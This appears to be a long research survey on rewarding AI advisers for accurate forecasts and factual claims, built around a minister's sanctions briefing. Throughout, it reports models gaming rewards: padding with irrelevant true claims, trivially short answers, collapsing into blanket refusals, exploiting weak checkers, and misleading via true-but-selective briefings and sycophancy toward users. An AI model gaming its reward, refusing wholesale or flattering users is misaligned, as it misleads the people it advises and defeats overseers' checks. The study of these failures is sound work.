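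Researchers can also check whether long-range forecasts contradict each other. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add to 100%. Chandak and colleagues tested this with questions that resolve as late as 2028. They say in their main text that training reduced inconsistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results in their appendix show reductions of only 15% and 4%. On questions about an event and its opposite, training increased inconsistency by 46% and 37% on the same two measures.

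AI forecasters also seem weaker on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if someone takes a particular action. The minister's question about what sanctions would achieve is one example. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement but thought the best human forecasters were still ahead.

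There is less evidence about how well these models forecast particular subjects. The 1,265 questions in the reinforcement-learning study include ones about the temperature in London and the result of a Southampton football match, so a good average score could hide poor forecasts about diplomacy.

### Calibration outside forecasting

Learning to forecast may also improve an adviser's calibration when it makes statements about the present and the past. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B, without giving it any news articles, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and on two sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Although it was trained only on forecasts, it was better calibrated on all three than the model it was trained from.

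The evidence that the training also reduces false claims is weaker. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, Chandak and colleagues claim that it reduces hallucinations (invented or false statements), measured on SimpleQA, but they give no figures. In the full paper, they make the weaker claim that better calibration can be used to reduce hallucinations. The abstract of a later conference version, *Curating the Future* (2026), mentions calibration on other benchmarks but not hallucinations.

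The full paper suggests replacing answers below 10% confidence with "I do not know". If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 5% confidence each, this removes about 95 false answers and 5 correct ones. If an overconfident model gives the same answers with 60% confidence, the rule removes none of them. Better calibration makes it easier to filter out false answers, even if the model's answers are no more accurate. The rule suits short answers with one confidence value each. A briefing on sanctions may contain dozens of claims, and a single confidence value for the whole text would not show the minister which are false.

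## Checking each factual claim as a reward

Developers can also score a long answer claim by claim. A program splits the answer into factual statements, looks for evidence on each one, and rewards the model according to how many it can confirm. This takes seconds or minutes. But an answer can contain no false statements and still give bad advice, as the flattering answer to the minister did.

### From a briefing to a score

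Suppose a sanctions briefing contains the sentence "The rival's currency reserves fell by a fifth last year, and its central bank has raised interest rates twice." The check takes four steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into two claims, one about reserves and one about interest rates, and names the country in each so that they make sense on their own.
2. A search engine or document index finds passages related to each claim.
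3. A language model reads the passages and labels each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. A formula combines the labels into a reward. The simplest is precision, the share of claims that are supported.

A sentence claiming that the reserves fell and that the bank raised rates more than once earns half credit if the reserves did fall but the bank raised rates only once. *DecomposeRL* (2026) cites evidence that judging the parts of a claim separately is better than judging the whole claim at once.

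Checking a briefing with 30 claims yields 30 verdicts, whereas its forecast yields one outcome after six months. More verdicts also make the reward less noisy. If 80% of a model's claims are true and errors are independent, the share of true claims in a 30-claim briefing will typically be within about 7 points of 80%. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) argues similarly for scoring every sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence, in addition to its final answer.

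*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method developed. FActScore (2023) measured the accuracy of biographies by splitting them into "atomic facts", each containing a single piece of information. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used this measure to train a model to prefer the more accurate of its own answers. SAFE (2024) extended the check to other subjects and added a step to discard irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm. It omits SAFE's relevance step because that step also removed many claims worth checking.

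### Short answers and padding

Precision is easy to exploit. A briefing with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8, while an answer that says only "The rival has a central bank" scores 1.0. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore combined three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer as better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. The table applies the formula to four invented answers, using natural logarithms and leaving out the relevance term.

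| Answer | Precision | F / (T + 1) | With detail term (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, eight supported | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| One trivial true claim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three trivial true claims | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The ten claims plus 20 true claims on other subjects | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.24 |

Adding 1 to the denominator removes the advantage of the single trivial claim, but three such claims still earn a higher reward than the useful briefing. The detail term corrects that but increases the reward for padding further. A relevance weight of 0.1 would not deter the padding in the last row, which raises the reward by 0.18 without the detail term and 0.29 with it.

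The researchers applied this reward to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the most accurate of its own answers to about 3,000 questions. Then they used GRPO on roughly 4,000 more, without division by the standard deviation. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, they compared several versions of the reward:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
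|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision gave the least useful answers, according to the GPT-4o judge in the last column. It had learned to add general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term mostly solved this problem, and it lowered precision by less than two points compared with rewarding precision alone.

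However, this term is a kind of approval reward, with a language model as the rater. During training, the judge compares the overall quality of two answers, so a confident and encouraging briefing might win the extra 0.1 for its tone. The experiments included no users with a preferred answer, so they can't show how often that would happen.

Speed was another obstacle, because the standard VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but the checker used 32 high-end graphics processors on top of the 40 that trained and ran the model. They did not have people verify the results, and they cite an estimate that doing so would cost $4 per answer. At that price, having people check four answers to each of 4,000 questions would cost $64,000. A government could afford this, but people couldn't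 check the answers within seconds.

### Grading the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward. Its checker compares the entire answer with passages from web pages saved in advance, and returns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Because it doesn't split the answer into claims, it checks two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore checker does in the same time.

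The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on questions from real chatbot conversations. On two sets of questions that call for long answers, training with the all-or-nothing reward cut the share of incorrect claims from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a model trained on VeriScore. The two models differed more on AlpacaEval, which tests general usefulness on ordinary requests. The all-or-nothing model's win rate went from 54.7% to 53.9%, while the VeriScore model's fell to 42.2%. The VeriScore reward in this comparison apparently had no relevance term, so it was a weaker baseline than the full formula above.

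All-or-nothing grading heavily penalizes doubtful claims. If a briefing has 30 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of contradicting the evidence, it will pass 55% of the time. Adding a report that an ally is buying the rival's exports, with a 20% chance of failing the check, lowers the pass rate to 44%. Under plain precision, which rewards the share of claims that pass, the same addition would lower the expected score by less than one percentage point. All-or-nothing grading therefore favors omitting the report, even if it's the most important thing for the minister to know.

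In biographies, the omissions were mostly harmless, since the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. But this depended on a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers.

### Paying for "I don't know"

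A model can also avoid errors by admitting ignorance. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues rewarded a correct answer with 1, a wrong answer with −1 and an admission of ignorance with 0. Their questions had short reference answers, so the checker could compare the model's answer with the reference without splitting it into claims. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had retrieved documents to read, training reduced its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. When the researchers gave admissions of ignorance the same −1 as errors, the model answered almost every question, getting 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong.

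The reward for admitting ignorance sets how sure the model should be before it answers. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If an admission earns a, answering pays only when p is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a:

| Reward for admitting ignorance | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
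| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 prevented 3.6 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 6.1 correct ones. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues adjusted this reward for each question according to how well the model could already answer it. In models that search for information, this raised precision by up to 10.3 points and slightly lowered accuracy.

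A generous reward for admitting ignorance can lead a model to refuse almost everything. Amatya and colleagues found this in KnowRL, which gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error. Their training runs collapsed into refusals when they used the learning rate in the published code or skipped the stage where the model learns to imitate examples. The version released by KnowRL's developers declined most of the difficult factual questions in SimpleQA, but its score still rose because the formula excluded refusals.

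A stated confidence is often more useful to a minister than "I don't know". If the model is 60% sure that the ally has signed a purchase agreement, it should give the minister that figure, and the calibrated rewards described earlier would encourage it to do so.

### How well the gains hold up

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factual accuracy, including KnowRL and the three-term reward, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They then used each method to train the same Llama model and tested the results on the same questions. The only significant improvements over the untrained model were a small gain in long answers and a misleading gain from a method called FAITH. The model trained with FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, because it had learned to give extremely short answers with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

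The reproduction used about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which weakens it as evidence against the three-term reward. The researchers say they can't tell from this run what the full method would achieve. In its original setup, their version raised precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

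In the reproduction, 36% of the biographies from the model trained on the three-term reward also contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, which was at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The reward rose with the number of such claims, as the formula implies, but this short training run gave no sign that the model learned to exploit this by padding its answers.

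### A true briefing that misleads

An adviser model could give the minister the following invented briefing. All its factual claims are true, including the order of events in the fourth sentence.

| Sentence in the briefing | Can a checker judge it? |
|---|---|
| The rival's currency reserves have fallen for eleven months. | Yes, supported |
| Its finance minister has called the decline serious. | Yes, supported |
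| Its currency is at a ten-year low. | Yes, supported |
| After the last sanctions, its government entered talks. | Yes, supported, but only as a sequence of events |
| Economic pressure brings this government to the table. | No, because this is a claim about causes |
| New sanctions are therefore likely to bring talks within six months. | Not until the six months are over |

A checker that extracts only verifiable claims would give this briefing a precision of 1.0 (4 out of 4). A more candid briefing with ten claims, one of them wrong, would score 0.9.

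The briefing is misleading in three ways. It leaves out the ally that is buying the rival's exports and the two years it took to arrange the earlier talks. Three of its six sentences describe closely related signs of financial weakness, which makes one piece of evidence look like several. It also moves from "after the last sanctions" to "economic pressure brings", which treats the sanctions as the cause of the talks, though the talks may have had another cause, such as a change of government.

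The checker could even mark the fifth sentence as supported if the search finds a newspaper column with the same opinion, although the column shows only that a columnist agrees. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier findings that feedback from an evaluator who can't fully check a claim can teach a model to mislead. If approval is also part of the reward, training could teach the model to put the flattery in the last two sentences, where the checker can't penalise it.

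Developers could make the causal claim easier to examine by requiring the briefing to include facts that would test it, such as how often this government has entered talks without sanctions and how often it has refused them under sanctions. A checker can verify both numbers. The minister could then see how little the single precedent establishes, although the numbers would not prove what caused the earlier talks.

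### Rewarding what the answer should include

Penalising omissions requires specifying what a good answer would contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models each write a checklist of required and optional points for every question, and a third model merge the two checklists. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, with different combinations of factual checking and checklist coverage as the reward.

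| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage (0 to 1) | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Factual check only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Factual check, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Training on the factual check alone made the answers more reliable but less complete, and training on the checklist alone did the opposite. The combined reward improved both measures, but kept only about 30% of the gain in fully supported answers that the factual check alone had produced. In a second model, it kept 58% of that gain and improved coverage.

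The combined reward is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W. G is 1 if the checker finds no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. C measures coverage, and without optional points it equals 0.8 times the share of required points the answer includes. W is again a preference for the new answer over the original model's answer.

In the original sanctions example, the candid answer included four facts and the flattering answer two. If all four are on the checklist, the candid answer earns 0.82 and the flattering one 0.66, leaving out W. The judge preferring the flattering answer would add only 0.1, which is too little to close the gap. But if the checker can't find evidence of the ally's purchases, the candid answer loses the whole 0.5 for G and drops to 0.32. Training would then favour the flattering answer because the candid one included a true fact that was hard to confirm.

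*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that penalises padding as well as omission. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision, the share of statements that are both necessary and correct, so it is low if either is low. With equal weights, the flattering answer has a coverage of 0.5 and a precision of 1, so it scores 0.67. A candid answer padded with four irrelevant facts has a coverage of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so it also scores 0.67. Without the padding, it scores 1.

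*Thomson* (2026) describes a reward for research reports based on whether removing a sentence would change the advice. This should discourage the repeated signs of financial weakness in the misleading briefing. But it can't detect that the ally is missing, because it only rates sentences in the report.

A checklist can reveal the omission only if it includes the ally, and the models that write the checklist may overlook the same facts as the adviser. In a ministry, the choice of required points is also political, because it determines what the minister must hear. Officials who already support sanctions could leave the ally off the checklist without adding any false statements to the training data.

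### When the checker is wrong

To measure VeriScore's errors, two researchers from the reproduction study each labelled the same 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, so the right label for some claims isn't obvious. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

Many true claims are probably rejected because the search fails to find the right document. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that gave long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. A model trained with such a checker learns to prefer widely reported facts. The fall in the rival's reserves may appear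 in hundreds of articles, while the ally's purchases appear in one shipping database.

The two kinds of checker treat classified facts differently. Suppose an intelligence report says the rival has secretly contacted a mediator, and the checker can search only public documents. A checker that requires support would reject this claim, so training would discourage the model from mentioning it. A checker that looks only for contradictions would accept the claim, but it would also accept an invented secret meeting, since public documents contradict neither. A ministry could let the checker search its classified files, but would then have to protect both the checker and any model trained on its verdicts.

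Recent events cause similar errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved their web pages before training, which is fast and works well for settled facts. But if the rival's central bank raises rates after the pages are saved, a correct report of the new rate contradicts them and gets a reward of 0. Searching the live web avoids this but makes the reward depend on the day of the search.

Official statistics can also change after publication. If a government first reports that exports fell by 4% and later revises the fall to 1%, a briefing written before the revision should give the first figure. A checker using today's documents would mark that briefing wrong, and might reward a model that gave the later figure before it was published. Developers should therefore save the evidence with its publication date, so that each briefing can be checked against what was available when it was written. They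 could also reward the model for calling the figure a first estimate, since that description remains true after the revision.

When facts are contested, the result of a check depends on whose documents the search returns. The rival's central bank may report ample reserves while exiled economists claim the reserves are nearly gone. One solution is to have the model name its source, and then check only whether that source supports the statement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a citation reward like this, in which a judge rates each cited statement as fully, partly or not supported by the passage. This is fairer to disputed claims, but a model can then pass the check by accurately reporting someone's partisan opinion. "According to a leading economist, sanctions will force talks by spring" passes if the economist said so, and the minister may still take it as evidence about the talks.

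Training can make these errors more common, because the model is rewarded for any false claim that the checker accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this with checklists for medical and scientific answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker, its scores rose sharply, while scores from a stronger panel of judges rose much less and then levelled off. The share of GPT-4o-mini's newly credited points that the panel rejected also grew, rising by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science by the end of training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, this share did not grow and stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

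Auditing the checker before training therefore isn't enough. Developers also need people to verify a sample of answers from late in training, when the model has had time to learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. At the estimated $4 per answer, verifying 250 answers would cost $1,000, though briefings that rely on foreign-language or classified sources would probably cost more to verify.

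## Does training for accuracy make a model resist the user's opinion?

Rewards for accurate forecasts and true claims don't depend on whether the user likes the answer. A model trained on them might therefore become more candid with a minister who has firm views. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. An accuracy reward gives no credit for agreement as such.
2. The training questions include users who state opinions.
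3. The model learns how much those opinions reveal about the truth.
4. It treats opinions the same way when someone asks for open-ended advice.

Developers choose the reward and the questions, so they can reward only accuracy and include users' opinions in training. It is harder to know whether the model will learn to weigh those opinions correctly and keep doing so on questions outside the training set.

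### How far an opinion should move a forecast

Training for accuracy does not directly reward agreement, but agreeing with users still tends to earn reward when they are usually right. By the covariance theorem, training then makes the model agree more often. This is desirable up to a point determined by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model puts the chance of talks at 30%, and an official says that talks are coming. Officials with this record say so in 60% of the cases in which talks follow and in 40% of those in which they don't, so they are right 60% of the time. The forecast should become

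(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39

Moving to 60% would be sycophantic because it ignores the evidence behind the original 30%. A forecast of 60% would be correct only if the model had started at 50%. If the official instead says that no talks are coming, the forecast should fall to 22%. The table shows the average Brier scores over many such cases.

| Response to the official | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
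|---|---|
| Move to 39% or 22% | 0.203 |
| Stay at 30% | 0.210 |
| Move to 60% or 40% | 0.240 |

Taking the official's word worsens the model's score by 0.037, about five times as much as ignoring the official does. By the earlier rule of thumb, when the official predicts talks, it takes about 90 questions to show that 39% is a better forecast than 60%, but about 460 to show that it is better than 30%. A short training run could therefore teach a model to disregard such officials entirely. Ignoring an official who is right 90% of the time would worsen the score by 0.126, so training should correct that mistake much sooner.

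A high success rate doesn't always make an opinion informative. Someone who says "no talks" in every case of this kind is right 70% of the time, but their opinion gives the model no information. An official whose view comes from newspaper reports that the model has already been given adds little.

Rewarding a model only for right or wrong answers is less precise than using the Brier score. Suppose the model puts the probability of talks at 45%, and the official's prediction that talks will happen justifies raising it to 55%. A model that must answer yes or no should then switch from "no" to "yes", even though the probability rose by only ten points.

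### Forecasting questions without a user

*Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, used forecasting prompts that consisted of a question and dated text, so the model had no user's opinion to learn from. But news articles are full of other people's opinions, and a model trained on them may learn to discount an envoy's optimism or a columnist's certainty. When the user is a minister, this would help only if the model treated the user's opinion like anyone else's.

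Atwell and colleagues measured how differently models treat beliefs attributed to the user and beliefs attributed to a third party. Their tasks included predicting how a negotiation would end and judging whether an action was moral. They also asked each model for a baseline probability without either kind of belief. They measured movement in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a move from 95% to 99% reflects much stronger evidence than one from 50% to 54%. The last column below applies each model's average total shift to a forecast of 30%.

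| Model | Shift for a third party's belief | Further shift for the user's belief | 30% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.08 | 0.62 | 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 | 58% |

About four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift appeared even when a third party, rather than the user, held the belief. If forecasting practice taught it to discount opinions in the news, that might remove most of its deference. The two Llama models' answers hardly changed when a third party held the belief, so the same practice would have little to correct and could leave their large shift towards the user's belief in place.

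*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of wording. Models followed a wrong opinion more often when it began with "I believe" than with "They believe", and the first-person wording changed the models' internal processing more, especially in the final layers.

Atwell and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model to revise its probabilities consistently. They asked it for its initial estimate and for how likely the evidence would be if the event did or didn't happen, then calculated the revised probability these answers implied. They trained the model on its own most consistent answers. This cut the extra shift for the user's belief from 1.16 to 0.12, but raised the shift for a third party's belief from −0.04 to 0.66. The model lost most of its special deference to the user but became more easily swayed by third parties. A test that only compared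 the user's influence with the third party's would have missed this second change.

### Training with opinions in the prompt

Developers can add users' opinions to the training questions. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used 800 true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths, and included a user's opinion in every training prompt. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and compared several rewards. One gave credit for the correct answer. Their main proposal, the Bayesian Truth Serum, can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

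Dražen Prelec devised the Bayesian Truth Serum for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The answer then earns

ln(share of respondents who gave it / share that respondents predicted)

An answer scores above zero if it is more common than the respondents predicted. Honest answers tend to score well because people treat their own view as evidence about what others think. People who don't hold a view therefore underestimate how many others do, which pulls the average prediction below the true share. The score also rewards respondents for accurately predicting how others will answer.

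Here, the respondents are 64 sampled answers to one prompt. Suppose 75% of them repeat the user's view and 25% contradict it, while the model had predicted 85% and 15%. Agreement scores ln(0.75/0.85) = −0.13 and contradiction scores ln(0.25/0.15) = +0.51, so training makes contradiction more common. The predictions determine which answer training favors. If the model had predicted that only 60% would repeat the user's view, agreement would have been more common than predicted and training would have reinforced it. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise temporarily while the predictions were still poor, and saw this in four of five runs with this kind of reward.

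The researchers tested the trained models by asking each of 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the answer changed. The table also includes a version trained to imitate correct answers to prompts with and without opinions.

| Training | Answers changed, before | Answers changed, after | Gain in accuracy with an opinion present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 23% | 4% | 13 points |
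| Reward for correct answers | 23% | 5% | 17 points |
| Imitation of correct answers | 24% | 1% | 22 points |

The run rewarded for correct answers is the closest published evidence for the argument. Its reward didn't measure agreement with the user, but it made the model about as resistant to the user's opinion as the reward designed to produce that resistance. The results of 4% and 5% differ by one question out of 100. The model's accuracy on questions without an opinion didn't change, so the gain came from handling opinions better rather than from knowing more.

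In five-turn conversations where the user repeatedly pressured the model, rewarding correct answers also delayed the model's first change of answer by an average of 0.67 turns, compared with 0.79 for the Bayesian Truth Serum.

But these were facts that someone could look up, and the model answered only "true" or "false". The researchers ran each version once and trained only SmolLM3 with the reward for correct answers. They tried the Bayesian Truth Serum on more models, but it barely changed the true-or-false results for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Reinforcement learning also wasn't necessary to get the effect, since imitation was the most effective method here and used about an eightieth of the computing.

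In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) also rewarded correct answers to users who made false claims or challenged true ones. They added a reward for each reasoning step that made the model more certain of the correct answer, and reported gains in truthfulness of 32% to 46%. When Mytsyk and colleagues rebuilt this method for SmolLM3, the share of changed answers fell only from 23% to 17%. Their version differed from the original in several ways, which may explain the weaker result.

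### Whom should the model believe?

A model that resists every user's opinion avoids adopting wrong opinions but also rejects correct ones, and some ministers have information that the model lacks. To weigh opinions properly, the model has to identify which users are likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues found little sign of resistance to the user's opinion in seven models with around 7 billion parameters. On average, the models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time. They agreed about as often with users who called themselves beginners as with users who claimed to be professors, and the difference was at most 4.4 points in any model. In the two models whose internals the researchers examined, the representations of these two groups of users largely overlapped.

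Yao and colleagues, by contrast, varied both who made a claim and how reliable that source was said to be, and found that base models ranked the sources in the same order as the models later trained from them. An explicit statement about reliability may be easier for a model to use than a job title. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) also found that status affected five models that work with images and text. Appeals to authority influenced the models' reasoning more than social pressure did in a single message, but less under repeated pressure. A model that reacts to status may still not give each person the weight that their record deserves.

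If a model can't tell informed users from uninformed ones, outcome training will teach it to treat them alike. Suppose half the users are right 75% of the time and the other half only 50%. The model initially puts the chance of talks at 30%, and then a user predicts that talks will happen. The model should raise its forecast to 56% if the user is informed and keep it at 30% if not. If it can't distinguish them, its best forecast is 42% in both cases, which is too low if the user is informed and too high if not. Outcome training can reduce this error only if the prompt contains a clue to each user's reliability and the model learns to use it.

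The training data also determine what the model learns about users' status. If ministers in the data are right no more often than interns, the model should learn to ignore job titles. It should learn to ignore users' opinions entirely if developers generate them at random. That would be a bad lesson for a model that will later advise people whose opinions may draw on intelligence reports.

### Resistance that goes too far

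Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the harm that resistance can cause. When the model answered correctly, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with evidence for the correct answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

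The researchers trained four models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When Llama 3.1 was trained only to keep correct answers under pressure, it gave in 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions. But it also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often when it received good evidence, and 49 points less often when the user presented that evidence as a personal view. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training reduced yielding by 42 points and made the model somewhat better at using evidence, so training a model to resist pressure doesn't always make it worse at accepting corrections.

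Training on both kinds of case helped, but the two abilities still failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues found that both abilities involve many of the same internal components, which may be why changing one without affecting the other is hard.

Even before this training, the models used evidence less often when the user offered it as a personal view than when it came as a neutral reference note. The difference averaged 7 to 15 points. Three of the four models also gave in to unsupported pressure about half the time or more. A minister could therefore sway such a model by expressing doubt, but have trouble getting it to accept a sound intelligence report.

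*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes a reward with separate terms for the two abilities. One requires the model's answers to stay the same when the user claims authority, and the other requires them to change when the evidence in the prompt supports the opposite conclusion. This would discourage the stubbornness that Ma and colleagues observed. However, the first term assumes that a claim of authority carries no evidence. If an official's statement is informative, that term would penalise the justified move from 30% to 39%.

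An outcome reward doesn't need this rule, because it penalises the model both for changing its answer without good reason and for keeping it when it should change. But it only discourages stubbornness if the training set includes enough users whose opinions or evidence improve the forecast. Mytsyk and colleagues couldn't detect stubbornness with their test, because it counted every changed answer as sycophantic, even a change from wrong to right. In one of their failed runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. In the prompt format used for training, it almost never changed its answer, but its accuracy was close to 50%.

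### From closed questions to open advice

A model might weigh opinions well in a forecasting exercise and still flatter a minister who asks for a briefing. The experiment on simulated shoppers gives a little evidence about whether the effects of training carry over to other situations. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping conversations, then tested them on TrustLLM, a general benchmark that includes a sycophancy score (lower is better). The score was 0.685 before this training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training on ratings given once the consequences were known.

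The changes go in the expected directions, but they are small and reported without margins of error. If the score is a simple share of answers, a test would need over 5,000 questions to distinguish 0.667 from 0.685 at the usual level of statistical significance. The training carried over more clearly to factual accuracy, where the model's score for answering questions truthfully rose from 0.41 to 0.52. Because the reward was a rating the customer gave later, these results are indirect evidence about training on outcomes themselves.

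Models trained to reason through problems provide another indirect test, because developers often reward them for correct answers in mathematics and programming. *Talked Out of the Truth* found substantial sycophancy in these models' written reasoning. Mistral-Small-4 had the highest average rate, 61% after a single message and 57% under repeated pressure. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's rate was 26 points lower under repeated pressure than after a single message. The results suggest that reasoning training doesn't eliminate sycophancy, but they can't show whether it reduces sycophancy because they don't include the same models without that training.

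Longer reasoning could even increase sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning had this effect because it gave models an opportunity to justify the user's opinion. Mytsyk and colleagues often saw a different failure in SmolLM3, in which the reasoning argued for one answer but the final line gave the other. A minister's staff would miss this mismatch if they checked only the reasoning.

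In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested ordinary written answers, which are closer to advice. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one. Two language models then read each answer and estimated how strongly it supported the claim, as if its writer were offering a fair bet on it. A Pander Score of 20 means that, in log-odds, the answer's support for the claim moves a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief.

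In August 2026, the leading models scored between +1 and +28 when users asked questions, and between +17 and +70 when users assigned a task, such as writing a report based on a doubtful assumption. The researchers counted only tasks in which the truth of the assumption mattered. The table illustrates these scores with a model that expresses 30% support for a claim when the user seems 30% confident in it, and shows how much support the model would express if the user seemed 70% confident.

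| Model | When the user asks a question | When the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 35% | 43% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41% | 58% |

All 18 models tested deferred more to the user when they had a task to complete. This is a serious problem for the transfer argument, because models answer questions in forecasting exercises, while a minister may ask for a speech or a memo on how sanctions will bring the rival to talks. A model could give a 30% chance of talks when asked directly, then write the memo as though talks were likely. Refusing would be unhelpful, but the model could write the memo and point out the doubtful assumption.

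### Mixing accuracy with approval

A company that wants its assistant to be pleasant as well as accurate will probably use both kinds of reward. Combining them weakens the pressure towards accuracy, by an amount that is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the justified forecast is p, the user's preferred figure is u, and the model loses points for the squared distance from each. If approval has weight w, the forecast with the highest expected reward is

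q = (1 − w)p + wu

Suppose the justified forecast is 39% and an official wants to hear 70%. We would expect the model to forecast 45% if approval makes up 20% of the reward, and 55% if it makes up half. Any positive weight on approval moves the forecast towards the official's figure.

Developers could avoid this by asking raters to compare only answers that state the same probability. Approval would then affect the wording but not the forecast. Raters could still prefer an answer that leaves out unwelcome facts, such as the ally buying the rival's exports, so developers would need to check separately for omissions.

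Using the rewards one after the other doesn't necessarily help. In the idealised solution that Shapira and colleagues analyse, each stage multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential of its reward. After two stages, the probability is

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(β₁r₁(y) + β₂r₂(y)) / Z

The exponents add, so the order of training doesn't change the final agreement rate. If accuracy training favours correction by a scaled gap of one, agreement falls from 30% to 14%. Approval training with an equal gap in favour of agreement then returns it to 30%. In the reverse order, agreement rises to 54% and then falls to 30%.

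This assumes that each stage penalises the model for moving away from where that stage began. If the approval stage instead penalises distance from the original model, its ideal solution keeps nothing from the accuracy stage, and agreement ends at 54%. Real training also stops before reaching the ideal solution and uses different prompts in each stage, so the order could matter in practice. For example, accuracy training that used only neutral questions might not counteract a later approval stage at all if users state their views in that stage.

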